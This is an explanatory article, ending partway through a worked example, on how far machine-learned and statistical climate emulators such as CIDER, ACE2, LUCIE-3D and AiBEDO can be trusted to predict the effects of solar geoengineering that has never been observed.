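# Trusting machine learning climate emulators to evaluate interventions never observed

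## What emulators are and why an untried intervention is hard to check

A climate emulator is a fast statistical or machine-learned model that researchers fit to the output of a slower climate model, or to a reconstruction of past weather, and then run in its place. The slower models take so much computing time that scientists usually can't run nearly as many simulations as they want. Some have begun to use emulators to explore solar geoengineering (also called solar radiation modification), the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth. Nobody has deployed it, and the world has not decided whether it ever will, as Kushnir (2026) points out in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*. So scientists can't yet check an emulator's map of a geoengineered 2060 against observations, as forecasters do each day with their weather forecasts.

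### Slow models and fast copies

An Earth system model is a physics-based simulation of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. It divides the planet into stacked grid cells, often about 100 km across, and solves equations for the movement of air, water, heat and radiation in short time steps. It uses approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a cell. Modelling groups choose different formulas, which is one reason their models give different results.

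Climate models take a lot of computing to run. CM4, a coupled ocean and atmosphere model from a US government laboratory, simulates 16 years a day on 6,399 processor cores, according to *SamudrACE* (2025), a paper about a CM4 emulator. At that speed, simulating a century takes about six days.

The model or dataset that an emulator imitates is its parent model. Many machine-learned emulators take the state of the atmosphere at one moment, output the state a few hours later, and use that output as the next input. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) sets out the scheme for ACE2, the second version of an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Slightly simplified, it is

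x(t + 6 hours) ≈ N(x(t), b(t), θ)

where x is the state of the atmosphere (temperature, wind, humidity and so on), b holds the inputs that come from outside, and θ is a large set of adjustable numbers. Training tunes θ to make the squared difference between the network's output and the parent's next state as small as possible. The laws of physics appear nowhere in that formula unless the builders put some in by hand.

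The gain in speed is large. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports about 775 simulated years a day on a single graphics processor for a later version of the same emulator, so a century takes about three hours. A smaller version of the network runs at 1,150 years a day. SamudrACE, which includes a full-depth ocean, runs at around 1,500 years a day and uses 3,750 times less energy than CM4.

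*Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of that speed comes from computing less. Clark and colleagues' emulator has eight vertical levels, while its parent has 79. The ocean half of SamudrACE takes five-day steps, while its parent takes 15-minute steps. Once Beucler and colleagues allowed for the longer time step, most of the apparent advantage of AI models over physics models running on graphics processors disappeared. Their comparison also leaves out the computing needed for training and for running the parent to produce the training data. The speed is still useful, but an emulator is a simplified version of its parent, and users need to know what its builders left out.

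Some emulators are much simpler and simulate no weather. Pattern scaling estimates regional changes by multiplying a fixed map by the change in global mean temperature. If the map's value for a region is 1.4 and the planet cools by 0.5 K, the estimated cooling there is 0.7 K.

### Ensembles and prescribed oceans

Climate varies even without outside influences: El Niño comes and goes, and one decade is warmer than the next. Climate scientists call this internal variability, and it means that a single simulation mixes the effect of an intervention with chance variation. The usual remedy is to run an ensemble, a set of simulations with the same outside influences but slightly different starting points. Averaging across the ensemble makes the effect clearer, and the spread shows how much the simulations differ by chance.

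A fast model helps here because it can run many simulations. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) started ACE2 from 12 different days and ran each copy 40 times through the conditions of 2001 to 2022. Each 880-year run took about 36 hours on one graphics processor, and the full set covers more than 10,000 years of weather. Groups that use physics-based aerosol models often run only three simulations per case.

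The version of ACE2 in that work was trained on a reanalysis, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model. The most commonly used reanalysis is ERA5, from the European weather centre. The emulator also runs with prescribed sea surface temperatures, which means that the user supplies the temperature of the ocean surface and only the atmosphere and the land respond. Climate modellers have long run physics-based models the same way because it makes them easy to compare. For solar geoengineering, however, it means the user must specify how much the ocean would cool, which is a large part of what one wants to find out.

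### How the two main proposals would cool the planet

A forcing is an outside influence that changes the Earth's energy balance, and scientists measure it in watts per square metre. Extra carbon dioxide is a positive forcing, and solar geoengineering would add a negative one.

Stratospheric aerosol injection would release particles, or gases that form them, about 20 km up. Sulphur dioxide, the most studied candidate, turns into sulphate droplets within days or weeks. The droplets scatter some sunlight back to space, which cools the surface. They also absorb infrared radiation, which warms the stratosphere and can shift winds and rainfall below. Aerosol optical depth measures how much sunlight the droplets block. A layer with an optical depth of 0.1 removes roughly 10% of the direct beam from an overhead sun, though most of that light still reaches the ground as diffuse light. The droplets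 fall out within a year or two, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. If the injections stopped, temperatures would return within one to two decades to close to what they would have been without them, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing for policymakers.

Marine cloud brightening would work much lower down, by spraying fine sea salt into low clouds over the ocean. Each salt particle gives water vapour another surface to condense on, so the cloud forms more and smaller droplets and reflects more light. The number of particles matters more than their mass, and climate models disagree widely about how strongly clouds would respond. For that reason, Visioni, Robock and colleagues (2026), in *The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP) contribution to CMIP7*, ask each modelling group to start with a test run at 100 million tonnes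 of salt a year. The group measures the resulting forcing, then rescales the spray to reach −2 watts per square metre, a little under 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The Royal Society judges that aerosol injection is much better understood than cloud brightening, and that both are less well understood than warming from greenhouse gases.

### Who builds these emulators, and for what

Reflective, an organisation in San Francisco that works on stratospheric aerosol injection, runs a public web tool. A visitor picks an emissions scenario, a temperature target and a start date, and within seconds the tool returns maps of temperature and rainfall, the tonnes of sulphur dioxide needed each year and a rough cost. Reflective's *The Simulator* explains that the regional maps come from pattern scaling and that producing them with a full climate model can take weeks of supercomputer time. Reflective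 offers the results as a way to understand trade-offs and warns against reading them as predictions. The shaded uncertainty bands come from three variants of one climate model, so they give almost no information about how the results would differ under another model.

Academic climate scientists also build such tools. GeoMIP, the international project that sets common geoengineering experiments for climate models, now lists training emulators as one purpose of its preparatory runs. Researchers have already used similar runs to build emulators such as CIDER, which imitates the response to sulphur injection. AI institutes and weather centres build most of the large machine-learned atmosphere models, and they designed them for other uses; ACE2, for example, has no aerosol input.

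Interest in deliberately intervening in the climate is growing, and in October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss it. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over deployment. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Gruener (2026) writes that after six decades of papers nobody can say whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly. That plan, Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, includes one to two years of work on surface climate emulators, and people will want to rely on the results those emulators produce.

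### One record, with everything changing together

Greenhouse gases, aerosols and ocean temperatures all changed together in the past, and there is only one past to learn from. This makes it hard to work out how climate responds to aerosols alone, and so to predict the effect of adding a new layer of them.

The Royal Society puts the cooling from human-made aerosols at about 25% of the warming from greenhouse gases. Suppose, in round numbers, that greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the planet by 1.6 K and that aerosols offset 0.4 K, for a total of 1.2 K. A world with 2.0 K of greenhouse warming and 0.8 K of aerosol cooling also warms by 1.2 K. A model fitted to the total could match the record well in either case and still be wrong by a factor of two about aerosol cooling, which is what a geoengineering study needs from it. Real data reduce this ambiguity a little, because pollution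 is patchy and some regions have cleaned up their air, but they don't remove it. Beucler and colleagues make the more general point that an emulator fitted only to observations or reanalysis may pick up correlations that fail in a climate where the influences no longer change together.

Solar geoengineering would create such a climate, because carbon dioxide would stay high while the surface cooled. Clouds respond both to the temperature around them and directly to the effect of carbon dioxide on infrared radiation. These two responses have occurred together in the historical record, but Beucler and colleagues name geoengineering as a case in which they might not. Rainfall would also be affected. According to the Royal Society, reflecting sunlight would reduce global rainfall by more than the same cooling achieved by lowering carbon dioxide. An emulator that in effect predicted rainfall from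 temperature alone would miss this difference, but would still look accurate for every year from 1940 to today.

AIMIP, a comparison of AI atmosphere models trained on reanalysis, left carbon dioxide out of the inputs entirely. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) attributes this choice to concerns about overfitting, which means matching accidents of the training data. Carbon dioxide has risen almost every year on record, so a network could use it mainly as a marker of the date. The concern is reasonable, since some trained models have failed to separate the effects of ocean temperature from those of carbon dioxide.

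A good score on the past is therefore weak evidence about an intervention. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models given the observed sea surface temperatures simulated the climate of 1979 to 2024 about as well as a conventional model, although some underestimated the warming trend. But those years contain no deliberate injection, and the sea surface temperatures already gave the models much of the information they needed to reproduce the climate.

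The Royal Society says that even after deployment, it might take decades to confidently detect the effect on surface temperatures because of natural variability.

### Pinatubo

The nearest thing to a trial run was the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines on 15 June 1991. The US Geological Survey's *Volcanoes can affect climate* puts the cloud at 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Quaglia, Timmreck and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive stratospheric aerosol models' response to different amounts and altitudes of SO2*, give satellite estimates of 14 to 22 million. The surface cooled by a few tenths of a degree. Perny, Sukhodolov and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the stratospheric temperature response to volcanic sulfate injections by Mt. Pinatubo*, cite estimates of up to 0.5 K lasting 18 to 36 months, and one recent estimate of only 0.2 K. The Geological Survey gives a peak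 of about 0.7 K. Published figures for the cooling still differ by a factor of three, even though Pinatubo is the best-observed large eruption.

Pinatubo is still valuable because it lets scientists compare aerosol models with a real cloud. Quaglia and colleagues compared six models with observations. In all six, the sulphate over the tropics declined from its peak faster than observed, and most of the models transported too much of it towards the northern mid-latitudes. Perny and colleagues add that models tend to overestimate the cloud's optical depth, possibly because they leave out volcanic ash. An emulator trained on one of these models would reproduce its errors.

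The larger difficulty is that an eruption is a single pulse, while geoengineering would continue for years. In GeoMIP's preparatory runs, models inject 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide every year for at least ten years and preferably 35. Over 35 years that makes 420 million tonnes, or about 21 Pinatubos with no recovery in between. Land cools faster than the ocean, so a short pulse cools the continents before the ocean has had time to respond. *Climate Response to Volcano-like Pulse Versus Sustained Stratospheric Aerosol Forcing* compared the two cases in one climate model. For similar global cooling, the pulse reduced runoff from land by about twice as much as the sustained layer did. If that model is right, scaling up Pinatubo to estimate geoengineering's effect on rivers would overstate the loss about twofold. The paper still describes eruptions as useful analogues because many of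 the same physical mechanisms are at work. That seems right, since Pinatubo can test parts of a model, though it can't show what decades of injection would do.

It offers even less to an emulator trained on reanalysis. ERA5 covers only a few eruptions of this kind, and ACE2's training data include the cool year of 1992 but no volcanic aerosol to explain it.

### Two gaps

With no record to check against, an emulator's error has to be taken in two parts. Write E for the emulator's answer, P for the answer its parent would give, and T for what the Earth would really do. Then

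E − T = (E − P) + (P − T)

The first bracket is the gap between the emulator and its parent. When this gap is small, the emulator has high fidelity. The second bracket is the gap between the parent and the Earth.

Researchers can measure the first gap directly. They keep some of the parent's simulations out of the training data, run the emulator under the same conditions, and compare the results. If someone proposes a new injection scheme, they can run the parent on it too, which takes some supercomputer time. In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) attributes much of the success of emulation to this ability to check the emulator against its parent.

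Held-out simulations provide no evidence about the second gap because they come from the same parent model and contain the same errors. Beucler and colleagues point out that such tests show how well an emulator matches its parent model, not how well it matches Earth. Evidence about the second gap has to come from outside the parent model, for instance from observations of the Pinatubo eruption or from the spread between models built by different groups.

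An invented example shows how an emulator can match its parent model closely and still be wrong about the climate. Suppose an injection programme cools some region by 1.0 K in parent A and by 1.5 K in parent B, and an emulator of A gives 1.1 K. The emulator is within 0.1 K of its parent, but the parents differ by 0.5 K, and halving the emulator's error would not reduce that difference. A published range of 1.1 ± 0.1 K would accurately describe how well the emulator matches A but would be badly misleading about the region. The parents' errors could also be larger than 0.5 K. A and B may share a faulty treatment of aerosols, and the real cooling might be 0.6 K, which is outside the range they span. Errors can also cancel. If the real cooling were 1.2 K, the emulator's error would happen to offset part of A's, and its estimate would be closer than A's.

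Training on a reanalysis shrinks the second gap for the past, because ERA5 stays much closer to the real atmosphere than any free-running climate model does. But nobody can rerun ERA5 with sulphur added to the stratosphere, so for an intervention there is no parent run to compare the emulator with, and the first gap can't be measured either. AIMIP has already run into a mild form of this problem. When its organisers had the models simulate an ocean uniformly warmer than the real one, the predictions diverged, and ERA5 has no data for such an ocean that could show which prediction was closest.

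## Choosing an emulator that can represent the intervention

An emulator can only estimate the effect of an intervention that changes at least one of its inputs. For example, a network whose inputs are ocean temperature, sunlight and carbon dioxide will return the same climate with or without an injection of 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, because the user has nowhere to enter it. So it makes sense to check the list of inputs before any accuracy figures, and that check alone rules out most of the best-known machine-learned models.

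An emulator's input may share a name with the intervention but represent a different physical process. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (2026) used a simple climate model whose sulphur equations assume short-lived pollution in the lower atmosphere. To match the cooling in a GeoMIP stratospheric injection experiment, that model needed far more sulphur than the experiment specifies, so entering the specified amount would produce far too little cooling. The paper therefore treats the run as a stress test rather than a realistic intervention.

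It also matters whether the training data ever varied the input in the way the intervention would. In *GCMagicc v1*, Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2026) describe an emulator with separate inputs for the forcing from greenhouse gases, aerosols, ozone, volcanoes and the sun. They trained it on 32 Earth system models and ERA5. A user could enter a geoengineering scenario, but volcanic forcing in the training runs comes in short bursts, and they warn that nobody has tested the emulator on solar geoengineering pathways. The forcing inputs are also global, so an injection at the equator and one at 60°N would give the network the same input if they had the same global forcing.

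### Response functions with fixed patterns

The simplest emulators take a yearly series of emissions or forcings as input. They use a response function, which describes how global temperature changes in the years after a single pulse, to add up the effects of every past year's forcing. They then multiply the total by a fixed map, as pattern scaling does. CIDER works broadly this way and takes sulphur injections directly as input. These emulators run almost instantly, and a user can follow each step by hand. They can represent larger or smaller amounts of an injection that their builders have already fitted, but an injection at a new latitude needs its own map.

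### From a set of forcings to a map

A second approach fits the map itself to the forcings, so that its shape can change. Mansfield, Nowack and colleagues (2025) do this by fitting a separate Gaussian process for every grid cell of HadGEM3, a British climate model. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts the result for new inputs from the training runs, giving more weight to runs with similar inputs. It also gives an uncertainty, which grows where there are few training runs nearby.

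Their emulator has nine inputs:

- the global concentrations of carbon dioxide and methane
- sulphur dioxide emissions in North America, Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and South America, each as a multiple of the present level
- smoke from biomass burning in the tropics, also as a multiple

The emulator outputs a map of the change in surface temperature, averaged over the first five years after a sudden change in the inputs. A user can ask what would happen if South Asia tripled its sulphur pollution or Europe ended its own. None of the nine inputs is stratospheric, so the emulator can't represent stratospheric aerosol injection.

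The training set is small because each run takes around 80 node-hours on a supercomputer. A common rule of thumb is ten runs per input, and Mansfield and colleagues made 80 runs. They chose the input combinations with a Latin hypercube, a sampling scheme that spreads points evenly across the range of every input. In a quarter of the runs, they let pollution go up to twice as far as the plausible range, because weak regional changes are hard to distinguish from internal variability.

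The emulator did well on 18 further runs. Its predictions fell within one standard deviation of the HadGEM3 result at about 76% of grid points and within two at 95%, compared with the expected 68% and 95%. Most of the uncertainty comes from HadGEM3's internal variability, so a better statistical method would gain little.

In one test run, where all the inputs were far above present levels, HadGEM3 warmed by around 1°C in most regions, but the emulator predicted much less because it exaggerated the aerosol cooling. Mansfield and colleagues point out that few training runs had similar inputs. They also suggest that the effect of aerosols on clouds levels off as pollution increases, which a nearly linear fit would miss. They recommend the emulator for realistic pollution scenarios and advise caution with very strong aerosol changes. That is reasonable for air quality policy, but geoengineering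 would be a very strong aerosol change. The five-year average is another obstacle, because the ocean would still be adjusting long afterwards.

### Adding the stratosphere as an input

In *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation*, Irvin, Han and colleagues (2025) started from ClimateBench, a public benchmark with four inputs: cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, methane, and maps of sulphur dioxide and black carbon emissions. None of these captures the effect of a stratospheric aerosol layer on radiation, so they added a fifth, a map of stratospheric aerosol optical depth. The map is zero everywhere in ordinary future scenarios, and in injection runs it shows where the layer is and how thick it is.

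They also assembled a training set, ClimateSuite, with 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models. It is the first machine-learning dataset of this kind to include aerosol injection, but the injection data are narrower than the dataset as a whole. The main text reports 39 injection experiments, while the appendix lists 16 scenarios, two of which are baselines without injection. Thirteen of the other 14 come from a single American model, CESM2-WACCM. The injection does vary considerably between scenarios. Some inject 12 million tonnes at one latitude between 60°S and 60°N, and others adjust the injection to hold a temperature target.

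The emulator, Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow, belongs to the same family of methods as modern image and video generators. It starts from a field of random noise and turns it into a realistic climate map in small steps. At each step, a neural network uses the current field and the forcings to compute the direction of change. During training, the network learns the directions that lead from noise to the parent models' maps. Different starting noise gives a different map for the same forcings, so a user can build an ensemble.

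The "pyramid" saves computation. The emulator first produces coarse maps for a decade, then refines one year of that decade, then the months of that year. It can produce maps for 2065 without simulating the earlier years, so errors don't build up from one time step to the next. The two smaller versions produce a century of monthly temperature and rainfall maps in one to two minutes on one graphics processor.

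For the injection test, Irvin and colleagues held out the only injection experiment from UKESM1, a British Earth system model. The training data included UKESM1's ordinary scenarios and CESM2-WACCM's injection runs, so the emulator had to predict the effect of injection in UKESM1 from examples in CESM2-WACCM. They compared the emulator with a U-Net of the same size, a standard image-processing network. Lower scores are better, and the paper gives the scores without units.

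| UKESM1 scenario | Measure | U-Net | Pyramid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol injection (held out) | Root mean square error | 0.883 | 0.727 |
| Aerosol injection (held out) | CRPS | 0.466 | 0.315 |
| Ordinary scenario (held out) | Root mean square error | 0.599 | 0.561 |
| Ordinary scenario (held out) | CRPS | 0.343 | 0.261 |

The pyramid flow's root mean square error under injection was 18% lower than the U-Net's. Its CRPS, a score for the whole spread of predictions, was 32% lower. Part of the CRPS advantage arises because the U-Net gives only one prediction and so gets no credit for a spread. The pyramid flow's global averages stayed close to UKESM1's for most of the run but were further off at the start.

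This is encouraging, because transfer between parents is harder than predicting another run of a familiar one. But the pyramid flow's error was still about 30% larger under injection than in the ordinary scenario, and one experiment in one model is a small test. Irvin and colleagues also compared the pyramid flow only with another neural network. A comparison with pattern scaling would have shown whether the extra complexity was needed.

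If an emulator takes optical depth as an input, someone must first estimate the aerosol layer that a given injection would produce, and aerosol models disagree about that, as the Pinatubo comparisons showed. Optical depth also doesn't indicate how much heat the particles absorb. Two materials could have the same optical depth but warm the stratosphere by different amounts, and the emulator would return the same maps for both.

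*Studying Climate Intervention Scenarios with Data Science Methods* (Connolly, 2025) starts one step earlier, with the injection. The user enters the place and rate of up to four injections, a carbon dioxide level, and starting maps of temperature and optical depth. One neural network predicts the next year's natural variation in temperature, another adds the warming from carbon dioxide, a third turns the injections into a map of optical depth, and a fourth uses that map to calculate the cooling. Subtracting one network's output from the next shows how much of the change comes from carbon dioxide and how much from the aerosol.

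Much of the training data comes from a purpose-built simulation in which the injection moves every two years to a random new place and a random rate between 1 and 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. This gives many examples of how an injection begins but few of how it continues. Connolly also used runs that inject at four latitudes at once. The optical depth network can use its own output as the next year's input, but it begins to drift after about 15 years. The final output is yearly temperature over land only.

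Connolly's own analysis of the training simulation found that ozone changed within two years of an injection. Injections at 30°S also warmed parts of Europe and Asia, probably because heating in the stratosphere altered the winds. The emulator can reproduce some of that warming, because the parent's land temperatures include it, but it can't show what happened to the ozone layer or the stratosphere.

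### Stepping the atmosphere forward

ACE2 and similar models simulate the weather six hours at a time, which makes them attractive for studying storms, heatwaves and other extremes that yearly maps don't show. ACE2 and LUCIE, a smaller emulator, both use a spherical Fourier neural operator, which breaks each map into waves that fit around the globe, adjusts the waves and turns them back into a map. Distant places can therefore affect each other within a single step, and the poles need no special treatment. ACE2 also corrects its output after each step so that the totals of dry air and water balance.

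In *LUCIE-3D*, Guan, Arcomano and colleagues (2025) set out to build an emulator that a small research group could afford. They trained it on 30 years of ERA5 in under five hours on four graphics processors. Its grid is coarse, with cells roughly 400 km across, and its atmosphere has eight levels. The network takes in surface pressure and, at each level, temperature, humidity and two components of wind. Its external inputs are land height, a land-sea mask, incoming sunlight, carbon dioxide and, in one version, sea surface temperature. It has no input for aerosol or ozone. The network computes the change over the next six hours and adds it to the current state.

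The vertical grid is also a problem, because its top two levels are at about 16 and 25 km and sulphur injected at 20 km would fall between them. Guan and colleagues report that LUCIE-3D's largest errors are in the stratosphere, mainly because it fails to reproduce the quasi-biennial oscillation, a cycle of roughly 28 months in which the tropical winds there switch from easterly to westerly and back. They note that ACE2 has similar difficulties there. Even with an aerosol input, both emulators would poorly represent the layer where the injection takes place.

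NeuralGCM, from Google, is a hybrid. A conventional solver computes the large-scale movement of air from the equations of fluid flow, and a neural network supplies what the solver leaves out, such as the effects of clouds and radiation, one vertical column at a time. Aerosols act first on radiation, so the solver depends on the network for the heating they cause. The network would not supply that heating for an untried intervention, so the physical solver does not make NeuralGCM better suited to evaluating one, even though it would move the air correctly if given the right heating.

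Meinshausen and colleagues compare published emulators and find that ACE2, NeuralGCM, LUCIE-3D and SamudrACE all lack separate inputs for the different forcings. They give partial credit to ArchesClimate-SSP, which emulates a French Earth system model. Adding an optical depth input to a model trained on ERA5 would help little because the record contains so few large eruptions.

LUCIE-3D and ACE2 both take incoming sunlight as an input, so a user could try to imitate the intervention by reducing it by 1%. But sunlight in the training data varies almost entirely with latitude, season and time of day, so a network could respond to slightly weaker sunlight as it would to a slightly different date. Dimming the sun also leaves out the heat that sulphate absorbs in the stratosphere.

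An emulator can take carbon dioxide as an input and still learn the wrong effect from it, as LUCIE-3D appears to have done. In the version with sea surface temperatures, the surface warmed by 0.21 K per decade when carbon dioxide rose as observed, close to ERA5. With carbon dioxide held at its 1981 level, the warming fell to 0.01 K per decade. This drop looks like a reason for caution, though Guan and colleagues take it as evidence that the network has captured the effect of carbon dioxide. The oceans warmed over those 40 years, and air over warming oceans should warm too, whatever the carbon dioxide level. If the ocean input rose in both runs, as it appears to have done, the network's warming depended on carbon dioxide when it should have depended mostly on sea surface temperatures.

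If an emulator has no input for a forcing, one possible workaround is to calculate separately how the forcing would heat the air and impose that heating on the emulator. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) examines a similar question for carbon dioxide by comparing how a historically trained emulator and a physics-based atmosphere model respond to the extra heating. The same approach might work for a sulphate layer, but someone would have to calculate the heating with a conventional radiation code and check the emulator's response against a full simulation.

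### Inferring the response from natural fluctuations

The difficulty with marine cloud brightening is that there are too few runs to train on. Its effects depend heavily on which patches of ocean are brightened, and modelling groups have simulated only a handful of the vast number of possible schemes. Hirasawa, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Exploration of Marine Cloud Brightening Impacts on Tipping Points*, avoid this problem by training their emulator, AiBEDO, on runs without brightening. AiBEDO estimates the effects of deliberate brightening from what follows natural month-to-month variations in clouds.

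The idea rests on the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, a result from statistical physics. It relates a system's average response to a small steady push to the way its own random fluctuations fade. In its classical form,

δy = [ ∫₀^∞ C_yx(τ) C_xx(0)⁻¹ dτ ] δf

Here δf is the forcing and δy is the average change in surface climate. C_yx(τ) is the covariance between radiation in one month and surface climate τ months later, which measures how much the two vary together. C_xx(0) is the covariance of the radiation field with itself in the same month. Multiplying by its inverse adjusts for the size of the natural fluctuations, and the integral adds up the effects over all later months.

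As a one-variable example, suppose a region's temperature fluctuates at random and its correlation with its value τ months earlier is e^(−τ/10). The integral of this correlation over τ is 10 months, so a steady forcing that pushes the temperature up by 0.02 K a month will eventually warm the region by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 K. This calculation doesn't require simulating the forcing, because the rate at which random warm spells fade determines how strongly the region responds to it.

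The theorem requires the forcing to be small enough for the response to be nearly proportional to it, so that twice the brightening gives twice the cooling. The classical formula also requires fluctuations that roughly follow a bell curve. Finally, the forcing must resemble patterns that natural variability produces, because the formula in effect divides by the natural variance of each pattern. If a pattern hardly ever occurs, its variance is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly magnifies small sampling errors.

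AiBEDO replaces the matrices with neural networks, one for each time lag:

δy(t) = Σ_τ (1/N) Σ_i [ A_τ(x_i + δf(t − τ)) − A_τ(x_i) ]

The emulator uses a separate network for each lag to predict surface climate that many months ahead. For each of 480 months of natural variability, it makes one prediction with the brightening added and one without. It averages the differences between these predictions over the 480 months, then sums the averages over lags of up to four years. Unlike a matrix, the networks can be nonlinear, so the response at each lag need not be linear and the fluctuations need not be normally distributed. Summing over lags still assumes that the effect of one month's brightening doesn't depend on the changes caused by earlier brightening.

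The networks take six maps of radiation, covering clouds and clear sky at the surface and at the top of the atmosphere, plus a map of land, and output temperature, rainfall and surface pressure. Hirasawa and colleagues trained them on 50 simulations of the same historical period, nearly 100,000 months in all, from CESM2, an American Earth system model. They subtracted the average of the 50 simulations from each one, which removed the seasons and the warming trend and left only internal variability.

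Kim, Ramea and colleagues (2023), in *Climate Intervention Analysis using AI Model Guided by Statistical Physics Principles*, explain that the method adds the brightening to real months because a map with a strong change in one patch of ocean and almost none elsewhere is unlike anything in the training data and produced spurious results. They also tried three kinds of network, and the simplest, a multilayer perceptron in which every point on the map connects to every other, did best.

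Hirasawa and colleagues then compared AiBEDO with full CESM2 simulations that brightened clouds over the north-east Pacific, the south-east Pacific and the south-east Atlantic at the same time. The pattern correlation, which measures whether highs and lows fall in the same places, was 0.83 for temperature, 0.72 for rainfall and 0.80 for pressure. With lags of only six months, Kim and colleagues got 0.68, 0.51 and 0.47 for the same three variables. AiBEDO reproduced the cooling of the tropical Pacific, the drying of north-east Brazil and the extra rain in the Sahel.

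AiBEDO's responses were generally too large, however, which pattern correlation does not measure. Hirasawa and colleagues suspect this is because they trained networks for only ten lags and interpolated between them. AiBEDO also warmed northern Eurasia where CESM2 cooled it slightly. Results were worse when clouds were brightened in a single region. The temperature correlation was 0.75 for the south-east Pacific, 0.48 for the south-east Atlantic and only 0.39 for the north-east Pacific. In the north-east Pacific case, AiBEDO produced much too strong a La Niña-like cooling, probably because El Niño and La Niña dominate the natural variability it was trained on. These errors are a serious weakness in a tool for choosing where to brighten clouds, because that choice depends on distinguishing the effects of each region.

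AiBEDO also starts from a change in radiation, so it does not model how sprayed salt brightens clouds, a process on which climate models disagree widely. To get the radiation change, Hirasawa and colleagues first ran CESM2 with brightened clouds and fixed ocean temperatures. Once a user has a map of that change, a projection takes about 10 processor-seconds, compared with about a billion for one full simulation, a factor of 100 million. Kim and colleagues, however, put the speed-up at a thousand.

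*HAiVA* (Hazarika, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that helps users check whether a forcing resembles the training data. It reduces each radiation map to a few numbers and plots the proposed brightening as red dots over the points for the training months. A dot far from those points is a good reason to distrust the result, but a dot among them is weaker reassurance, since the map may be unusual in a way the few numbers don't capture.

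Hirasawa and colleagues hope to extend AiBEDO to stratospheric injection, where the theorem's conditions look much harder to meet. Internal variability does not produce a lasting sulphate layer around the globe, and subtracting the average of the 50 simulations removed the effects of volcanic eruptions along with everything else the simulations had in common.

### The families compared

In the last column, a process counts as missing if the emulator has no input or output for it. The emulator may still include the process's effect on the surface indirectly, if the parent model simulated it.

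| Family | Inputs | Outputs | Speed | Missing processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response functions with fixed patterns, such as CIDER | Yearly emissions, forcings or injections | Global mean change and scaled maps | Almost instant | Changes in the shape of the pattern; usually ozone change and stratospheric heating |
| Gaussian process (Mansfield and colleagues) | Two greenhouse gases, seven regional pollution levels | Map of surface temperature change over five years | Seconds | All stratospheric aerosol, ozone change and heating; slow ocean response |
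| Pyramid flow (Irvin and colleagues) | Greenhouse gases, pollution maps, stratospheric optical depth | Monthly to decadal maps of temperature and rainfall | A century of months in one to two minutes (smaller versions) | The step from tonnes injected to optical depth; ozone change; stratospheric heating |
| Four linked networks (Connolly) | Injection sites and rates, carbon dioxide, starting maps | Yearly optical depth and land temperature | No figure published | Rainfall, ocean temperature, ozone change, stratospheric heating |
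| Learned time-stepping (ACE2, LUCIE-3D) | State of the atmosphere, sunlight, carbon dioxide, usually ocean temperature | Weather every six hours | About 775 years a day for a later ACE2 | Aerosol, ozone change, heating by aerosol |
| Hybrid time-stepping (NeuralGCM) | State of the atmosphere, sunlight, ocean temperature, sea ice | Weather in short steps | Far less computing than a conventional model | Aerosol, ozone change, heating by aerosol |
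| Natural fluctuations (AiBEDO) | Maps of the change in radiation | Average change in temperature, rainfall and pressure | About 10 processor-seconds | The step from spray to brighter cloud; ozone change; stratospheric heating |

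## A worked example of emulating sulphur injection

CIDER, the response-function emulator for sulphur injection, is simple enough to work through by hand. It contains no machine learning, as Farley, MacMartin and colleagues explained at a workshop in *Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for Scenario Space Exploration* (2025). *A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration* (Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) fitted it separately to two parent models, CESM2-WACCM and UKESM1.

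CIDER extends an emulator that projected only global averages, adding the latitude of injection and regional maps. *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection* (2024) trained the earlier emulator on four disrupted deployments: an abrupt stop, a ten-year phase-out, and pauses of one and two years.

### From tonnes to optical depth

The user enters a monthly injection rate at each of seven latitudes: the equator and 15°, 30° and 60° in both hemispheres. Longitude makes little difference because stratospheric winds spread the particles around the globe. Farley and colleagues say seven latitudes are enough because, in CESM2, some combination of them can approximate an injection anywhere else.

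CIDER first works out how long the particles from one month's injection go on blocking sunlight. It uses an impulse response, which describes what follows a single brief input:

g(t) = β · exp(−(α + γq)t)

Here t is the number of months since the injection and q is the injection rate, in millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide a month. β sets how much optical depth each million tonnes adds. α is the rate at which the layer decays when injections are small, and γ makes it decay faster when they are large. Without γ, doubling the injection would always double the optical depth, but in the parent models the increase is smaller, partly because droplets in a thicker layer grow larger and fall out sooner. Each latitude has its own α, β and γ.

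The global mean optical depth, A, is the sum of what remains from every earlier month:

A(t) = Σ g(j) · q(t − j), for j = 1 to t

This sum is called a convolution. Here q(t − j) is the amount injected j months ago, and g(j) is the optical depth that each million tonnes of that injection still provides.

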